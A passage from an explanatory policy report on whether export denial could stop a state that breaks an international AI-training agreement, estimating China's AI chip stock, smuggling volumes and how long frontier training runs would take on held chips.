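# Export denial against a state that breaks an AI agreement with chips it already holds

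## What breakout and export denial mean for an AI agreement

Export denial is the refusal to supply a state with computing goods and services after it has broken an AI agreement. These include AI chips, their parts, the machines that make them, the servicing of those machines, and computing power rented from data centres abroad. An AI agreement is a treaty or similar bargain between states that limits the training of advanced AI models. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and controls on the chip trade are a large part of them.

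Suppose a state has signed an AI agreement and owns a large number of AI chips, which it uses for permitted work. It then begins to train a forbidden model. Some weeks later the other signatories find out, confront it, and stop all sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to it. The training run continues, because chips already installed in a data centre need electricity and upkeep but no further deliveries. If the run ends before the shortage affects the state, the state has its model, and export denial has at most made its next steps harder.

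A breakout is a violator's push to build a forbidden model before others can stop it. Breakout time runs from the start of that push to a usable forbidden model. The response window is the part of breakout time left after detection, when a response can still change the outcome. The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran capped its centrifuges and uranium stock to keep that time at about a year.

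### Chips, training and the size of a run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model. AI chips can do both, so a data centre that serves customers with a permitted model one month could train a forbidden one the next, if the connections between its chips are fast enough.

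One arithmetic operation in all this is a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The usual yardstick for chips is the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text on the website of a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, puts one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP per second. That is peak speed. Real workloads achieve only a share of it, the utilisation, so the length of a run is roughly

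total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

Doubling the number of chips roughly halves the time needed for a run of a given size. How fast a state could break out therefore depends largely on its chip stock, meaning the AI chips that it or its companies already hold.

### What an agreement might forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out one version in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers regard superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Their limits are therefore strict, and states that are less worried about superintelligence would presumably set looser ones.

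Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is well below even the 2025 frontier. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model. That uncertainty also makes breakout time hard to estimate. A violator breaks the rule when its run passes 10^24 FLOP, but nobody knows how much further the run must go to produce a model worth breaking the agreement for.

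A second rule would require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It has the same limit, gives each state 120 days to gather its clusters into declared facilities, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any of them within 12 hours from an international airport. The limit is sensible because owners of smaller clusters could hardly break the ban. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 of them would need about three days. Inspectors should therefore focus on the owners of large clusters.

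These limits would shift as algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of computing yields, improves. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. Two years of that would cut the size of the run to a ninth, and breakout time on an unchanged chip stock would shrink with it. Single inventions have also brought large gains. By one estimate in their paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, which they admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

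If a state breaks the rules, or an outsider builds toward superintelligence, the plan proposes escalating responses. These begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, where export denial would belong, and rise to whatever means states have to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Supporters of the plan understand the most severe responses to include destroying data centres.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if chips continue to exist, a state that decided to flout the agreement might succeed before others could stop it. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues nevertheless leave the chips in place so that people can go on using existing AI models, although a violator could turn any chip left in service for inference to training. They are betting that strong verification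 and political will would make up for the shorter warning, but the passage gives no estimate of how long breakout would take with the chips still in place.

A more modest agreement would have the same problem. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, describes a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without limiting what either may build. A state that broke this deal by hiding a run could still finish the run on chips it already had.

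### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have no binding limit on AI training and no agreement to declare training runs. They have only a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents, both announced after a summit in Washington in late September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought even this might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

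The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an understanding on AI that covered weapons rather than training. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's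 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Xi spoke in Shenzhen about guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. An American president who holds to that position will not sign an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

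On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. These standing export controls limit the same goods as export denial, but they apply before any violation. They reduce what denial could later cut off, because a supplier can only withhold what it still sells. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which The Straits Times describes as a second-tier chip, was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them.

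### Open and secret violators

The state in the opening case trained in secret until others caught it. A state could also break out openly, and almost every number that follows depends on which it does.

An open violator announces that it is leaving the agreement, or sends the inspectors home, and uses all its declared chips for training. It has the most chips, so its training run is the shortest. But everyone knows on the first day what it is doing, and the inspectors' registers list where the chips are.

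The secret violator stays in the agreement, keeps its declared chips on permitted work and trains on hidden chips. A big cluster is hard to hide. The War on the Rocks article describes it as a physical industrial installation whose power, cooling and networking needs outsiders may notice. The hidden stock is therefore likely to be smaller than the declared one, and the training run slower. But other states benefit from the slower run only if they know about it, and detecting it may take most or all of the breakout time. A state might also begin in secret and, once discovered, continue openly with its declared chips added. It would then have the secret violator's head start and finish at the open violator's speed.

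Scher and colleagues accept that their inspections are meant to find secret projects and do not prevent open ones. For open projects, they rely on enforcement and on nonproliferation, which mainly means export controls against states outside the agreement. A state that leaves the agreement immediately becomes an outsider, but it keeps a full stock of chips, which the outsiders those controls were designed for do not have.

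### The two clocks

Two clocks start when a breakout begins. One is the violator's, and it stops when the forbidden model is usable. The other belongs to the states that want to prevent this, and it has three parts. Detection delay is the time until they know of the breakout. Decision time is what they then need to agree on a response and put it into effect. Denial lag is the time from that moment until the violator has too little computing power to finish its run as planned. Export denial can affect the first forbidden model only if

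detection delay + decision time + denial lag < breakout time.

The response window is breakout time minus detection delay, and it must cover both decision time and denial lag. If a hypothetical breakout takes 100 days and others discover it on day 40, the response window is 60 days. If governments then take 20 days to decide, denial has 40 days to cut the violator's computing power.

States can shorten detection delay by accepting more inspection, but this exposes more of their secrets. The War on the Rocks article describes the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its soil and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The talks produced no complete ban, and the treaty that the parties signed that year left out underground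 tests, which were the hardest to verify. States negotiating AI inspections would face a similar trade-off. Logs that reveal a forbidden run could also reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and a government that fears this may prefer a regime that detects cheating late.

How long a decision takes depends on who makes it. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It lets a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection of a suspected site, with no veto for the great powers. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, so if either broke the agreement, the other would have to respond without a majority. The parties could save time by agreeing in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, as the War on the Rocks article proposes.

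Denial lag is harder to shorten, and it differs from one good to another. The owner of a foreign data centre can cut off a tenant at once. This could matter a good deal, because before the November rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A ban on new chips takes away only chips the violator would have received later. A ban on chipmaking machines takes even longer to have an effect, because it takes away chips that the violator's factories would have produced later still.

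None of these measures removes working chips from the violator's own data centres. If those chips are enough for the run and last until it ends, the denial lag is by definition longer than the breakout time, and the inequality fails even if detection and decision are instant. The open violator comes close to that case because its detection delay is nearly zero. The remaining questions are how many chips it holds and how long they would need to finish the run.

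## How many chips a violator would already hold

Researchers have studied China's stock of AI chips closely, largely because the United States has spent four years trying to limit it. China is therefore the easiest case to work through. The same steps apply to any other party to an AI agreement, including the United States, which holds several times as many chips.

### World totals and China's share

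The latest comparable figures, for the end of 2025, come from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The five American companies therefore owned about 14 million, of which Google owned around 5 million.

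The Chinese share comes to about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes both and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the chips came from | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
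| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The chip stock should exclude the rented chips, because export denial can apply to them. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China.

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The Chinese government's figure may be lower. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which an official claimed that China had 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That would be 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official was counting 16-bit operations, or half that if he meant simpler 8-bit ones.

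All these numbers describe peak speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures in 8-bit operations. This measure does not include memory, software or the speed of the links between chips. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese-made chips reach their advertised speeds.

### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Researchers know least about the smuggled chips in the domestic stock. These chips are also the most useful to a secret violator, because the export records inspectors would consult do not show where the chips ended up.

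Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI calls the median roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's figures give the same result if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate replaces the lower one in the table.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first counted the chips in every alleged case from 2024 and 2025 in which chips left the legal supply chain, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggled chips (with a range of 10 to 80 per cent). The resulting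 median was 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips a dealer might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000. The published figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the documented chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though they explicitly allege in the indictment that only $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Neither case is proven. The detection rate is also largely a guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and if investigators catch only a tenth of the trade, the total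 is far above the median estimate.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's number for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed their method for the Chinese end of the trade.

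Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap represents servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia. Some of these chips may also appear in the documented cases.

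C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller quantities in public records: 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought over about six months, and 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and expects the true volume to be much larger. Its findings are good evidence that these routes exist, but weak evidence of the total volume.

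### How a stock grows before a control takes effect

Buyers can keep acquiring chips from the first sign that an export control is coming until the control works as intended. China has added to its stock this way several times.

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The United States took a year to restrict those chips too. ChinaTalk estimates that by then Chinese customers had bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, and that the H800s alone matched the arithmetic speed of 116,000 H100s.

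Nvidia next designed the H20, which has only about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but very good for inference. China bought about 1.5 million of them before the US required an export licence in April 2025. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes orders that three Chinese firms placed for over 1.3 million H20s while the chip was legal, which would have more than doubled China's stock of it.

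Smuggling grew after legal sales became more restricted. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when Washington banned the H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024.

A violator's stock also includes parts for chips it has yet to assemble. A finished AI chip combines a die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data. Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, probably obtained nearly three million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a front company, Sophgo, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). Chinese buyers also stockpiled memory in 2024, after word of a coming US ban leaked and before the ban took effect. A violator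 with both parts in stock could keep producing chips for some time after its foreign suppliers stopped. Memory would probably run out first. One forecast of Chinese output that CNAS uses assumes that Huawei's production in 2026 depends on how much memory it can get.

### The H200 rule and what China received

In January 2026 Washington loosened its export controls and allowed sales of the H200, which has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it roughly six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip Chinese firms could buy legally. The rule capped sales of each chip to China at half the quantity American customers had bought. CNAS calculated that China could therefore buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice as many as CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026.

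China received far fewer. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. By August ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The main obstacle was now Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

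In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two unnamed people. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Based on CNA's prices, an H200 in a server cost about $37,000 in mainland China a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. Most of the 600,000 would have had to arrive after the official's testimony in July, so either the number is too high or many of the chips came by a route that Nvidia does not count as a sale to China.

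If the Hong Kong stockpile is anywhere near that size, it matters for a breakout. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, so for now they add nothing to China's computing power. But the mainland is a short drive away, the only approval still missing is Beijing's, and export denial could not recover the chips.

By a rough estimate, China would hold about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 without any new smuggling, or about 2.9 million if smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The lower total combines the roughly 2 million China held at the end of 2025, about 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to add, and perhaps 50,000 from the delivered H200s. The CNAS figure is the average of two widely differing forecasts. Neither total includes the Hong Kong chips. Chinese factories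 may also have produced more than CNAS expected, although *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats two million Huawei chips in 2026 as a very aggressive assumption.

### From total stock to usable stock

No state could use all its chips for one training run. The number it could use depends on several factors that no public source has measured for China.

Some chips are not running, perhaps because they are in transit, in storage or broken. Installation also takes weeks or months after delivery. If Epoch AI's guess for the world also holds for China, about four-fifths of China's chips are in operation.

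The remaining chips are scattered across many sites. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by an American intelligence company, describes a network of over 250 AI data centres that China was building. Two million H100-equivalents spread over 250 sites would average 8,000 each, though the largest companies presumably have much bigger clusters. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes planned sites in western China that would have had about 3,000 chips each. According to CNAS's comparison, even the world's largest data centre had room for only about 450,000 H200-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a training run using most of China's stock would have to span many sites.

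Training a model across data centres in different cities is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange their results. Fast cables connect thousands of chips inside a good cluster, but the links between cities are slower, so the chips spend more time waiting. ChinaTalk said that the delay in reaching overseas data centres probably ruled them out for large-scale training, while a reader replied that the delay was no real barrier and that China's rules on sending data abroad were a bigger one. For an open violator, the relevant distances are those within China, which are shorter.

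The chips also vary in type. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C provides more computing power than any other model in China, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and H20s add 220,000 that are better suited to inference. Most of the smuggled chips are Nvidia's best. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 they were split about evenly between the H100's generation and the newer, faster Blackwell generation. Engineers usually use one type of chip for a training run, because different types need different software and the faster chips sit idle until the slower ones finish. Nvidia also doesn't support smuggled chips when they fail.

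There is some evidence that Chinese companies train on banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

Electricity limits how many chips a violator could gather in one place. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre needs roughly twice the power its chips draw, because it also has to run other equipment. A site with a hundred thousand H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts. Existing sites already have power for their chips, so a violator in a hurry would probably use its largest clusters and leave the remaining chips where they are. The smaller sites could still run experiments or produce training data.

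Finally, most chips are already being used to answer customers' questions, recommend videos and train permitted models. A state that violates the agreement openly can take them over if it accepts that this work stops. CNAS points out that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and the security services. An American government would find more chips to take over, owned by fewer companies. By Epoch AI's best guess, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while the five largest owners had about 14 million, some of which they rent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

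Suppose that China holds 2.4 million H100-equivalents, that four-fifths are running, and that half of those are in clusters good enough to train together. If China violated the agreement openly, it could then use about a million. The one-half figure is only an assumption, and if it were one-sixth, the total would be closer to 300,000.

### What a secret violator could hide

A state that breaks the agreement in secret has only the chips it has hidden. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to control AI development together under what the group calls Plan A. The group estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text. Most chips are in data centres too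 large to hide easily, and the governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The group's median estimate is that a competent secret project in China could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, which was about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It thinks the figure for a secret American project is probably similar, though it has studied that case less. It also considers it possible that neither side would try. In the scenario, which is set later, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of some 200 million worldwide, or only 0.25 per cent.

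These are forecasters' judgements about a situation that has never occurred, and they assume that both governments open their records and admit each other's auditors. Smuggling is the main reason to doubt them. Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because the paper trail often ends at a shell company in a third country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even if inspectors had found every legal chip, they would have had to find more than half of the smuggled ones by other means to locate 98.5 per cent of the total. The task may be easier by the date of the scenario, when 660,000 smuggled chips would be about 0.3 per cent of a stock of 200 million, but only if smuggling has not grown along with the stock.

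If every smuggled chip stayed hidden, a secret violator in China would have had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than six times what the AI Futures Project's percentage implies. That is very unlikely, because dealers sold many of these chips in lots of a few hundred to private buyers, and the government would have to collect them without anyone revealing it and then hide a large data centre. A figure near 100,000 seems more plausible for a state that begins to hide chips after signing. A state that planned to cheat from the start could hide more by setting aside smuggled chips and part of its own factories' output before the first inspectors arrived.

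## How long a frontier training run takes on a held stock

In China, an open violator could put perhaps 300,000 to a million H100-equivalents into one training run, and a secret violator about 100,000. The time those chips would need follows from the formula introduced earlier:

run time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, a short piece of text that the model learns from. About two of these operations are used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.8 × 10^25 training FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens.

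The number of chips includes only those working on the run, converted to H100-equivalents. The table below rounds the H100's peak speed up to 10^15 FLOP per second. That speed applies to 16-bit numbers, and a run using less precise 8-bit numbers can go faster. Utilisation is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The table assumes 40 per cent.

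On those assumptions, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes them 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

| H100-equivalents in the run | 10^24 FLOP (proposed limit) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^27 FLOP (assumed larger run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 48 days | 16 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
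| 1 million | 42 minutes | 14 days | 145 days |
| 2 million | 21 minutes | 7 days | 72 days |

A violator with 100,000 chips would need no more than seven hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so nearly all of its breakout time would come after it had broken the rule.

The training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 was the largest Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026.

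### How large frontier runs have become

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took more. OpenAI called it its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported that the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the run used roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Nautilus' interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the run took "probably four to six months".

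At 40 per cent utilisation, those figures give between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or up to about 3 × 10^27 if OpenAI trained in 8-bit numbers. The estimate is rough, because the length of the run is an outsider's guess, but it fits the trend. Epoch AI finds that the FLOP used to train frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and five times Grok 4's total would be 2.5 × 10^27. The run in the table's last column is therefore perhaps two to five times the size of Astra's.

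Strong models do not always need the largest training runs. Rahman cites an estimate that training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 19 days. GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argued that this reduction would not last and that GPT-6 would probably need much more compute.

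Companies also let their runs last longer than they have to. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year went to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Astra's run would have occupied about a seventh of that fleet, and a smaller share of the larger fleet OpenAI has built since. A government that stopped other work could use a bigger share of its chips and finish sooner.

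Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models found that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better chips and methods and overtake the earlier run. This limit is commercial, so it is little guide to how fast a state in a hurry could train a model.

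*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also supports the middle of the table. Lee estimates that the world's largest data centre at the end of 2025 could perform more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that one site could have matched Grok 4's total in a little over five weeks. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP to about a month. However, Lee counted many separate runs side by side, and a single very large run is harder to keep efficient.

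### Why a breakout takes longer than the formula suggests

The assumed utilisation of 40 per cent is fairly generous. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Rahman puts the run at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. These two figures imply about 33 per cent utilisation of the chip's 16-bit peak. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main stage of training on H800s, which have slower links. At 20 per cent, every training time in the table would double.

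Reinforcement learning is slower still. In this later stage, the model attempts large numbers of problems, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Most of the work is inference, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, so both ranges are rough. If a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were half ordinary training at 40 per cent utilisation and half reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, a million chips would need 36 days instead of 14.

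China's stock may suit reinforcement learning better than its total size suggests. Its H20s are good at inference, so they could generate the attempts that the model learns from. Rahman also notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites than the main stage of training is.

How many chips can work on one run is uncertain. The times in the table halve whenever the number of chips doubles, but the rows for a million chips or more go well beyond what OpenAI used for Astra. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, Epoch AI assumed that a company could gather only 10 to 40 per cent of the available supply for a distributed run. If that held for a state with 2.4 million H100-equivalents, it could use between 240,000 and 960,000. A state might gather a larger share, because it can take over chips that a company would have to buy or rent.

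Spreading a frontier training run across many data centres looks technically possible in theory. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run on 3.7 million Blackwell chips that would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. According to Rahman, the plan would link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. A violator without such connections before the breakout would have to build them during it or accept a slower run.

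Rahman simulated the opposite extreme, in which a developer hides its chips at thousands of small sites, each with no more than 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection. To reduce communication, groups of sites train separate copies of the model for a number of steps and then average the results. The copies drift apart between averages, which wastes some of the computation, and small sites lack the memory for a large enough model. With 4,706 sites and up to two years, the developer could perform 10^26 FLOP, but the model would be only as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. By the formula, a cluster with the same 75,000 or so chips could do that smaller run in about eight days.

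The 10^24 limit is much easier to break this way. In Rahman's simulation, two small sites using $1.6 million of hardware were enough. Rahman also cites recent experiments in which developers mixed different chip types in one run without harming the model. This might let a violator use more of a mixed stock.

Some chips will fail during a run on hundreds of thousands of them, which adds further delay. Engineers save copies of the model at intervals, and after a serious failure they restart from the last copy and repeat the work done since. If this took up a tenth of the total time, a 29-day run would take 32 days. More time is lost when replacement parts run out.

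### Experiments before the final run

The final run is usually a small part of the computing that goes into a model. Developers first test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on computing for research and development.

| Company | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs |
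|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the final runs from the models each company released, assuming a three-month lag between spending and release. The error bars are wide; for example, excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12 per cent.

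These shares measure spending rather than FLOP. This helps in estimating breakout time, because a company pays for chips by the hour, even when they are doing little. If a violator had to do a similar amount of experimenting on the same chips after the breakout began, a project with a 14-day final run on a million chips would take 64 to 151 days.

That probably overstates the delay. A company's research budget also covers ideas for later models and work that leads nowhere, and a violator that wants one model could cut much of this spending, but not all of it. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher whom CSIS quotes, calls the final run alone "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". A government that took over chips from several companies would also have to make the companies' teams and software work together, and would want trial runs before it committed a million chips to a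 single attempt.

The state would also need training data. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the supply of human-written text will stop growing around 2028. Developers increasingly use existing models to write more training material, which also takes computing power.

### What a violator can do in advance

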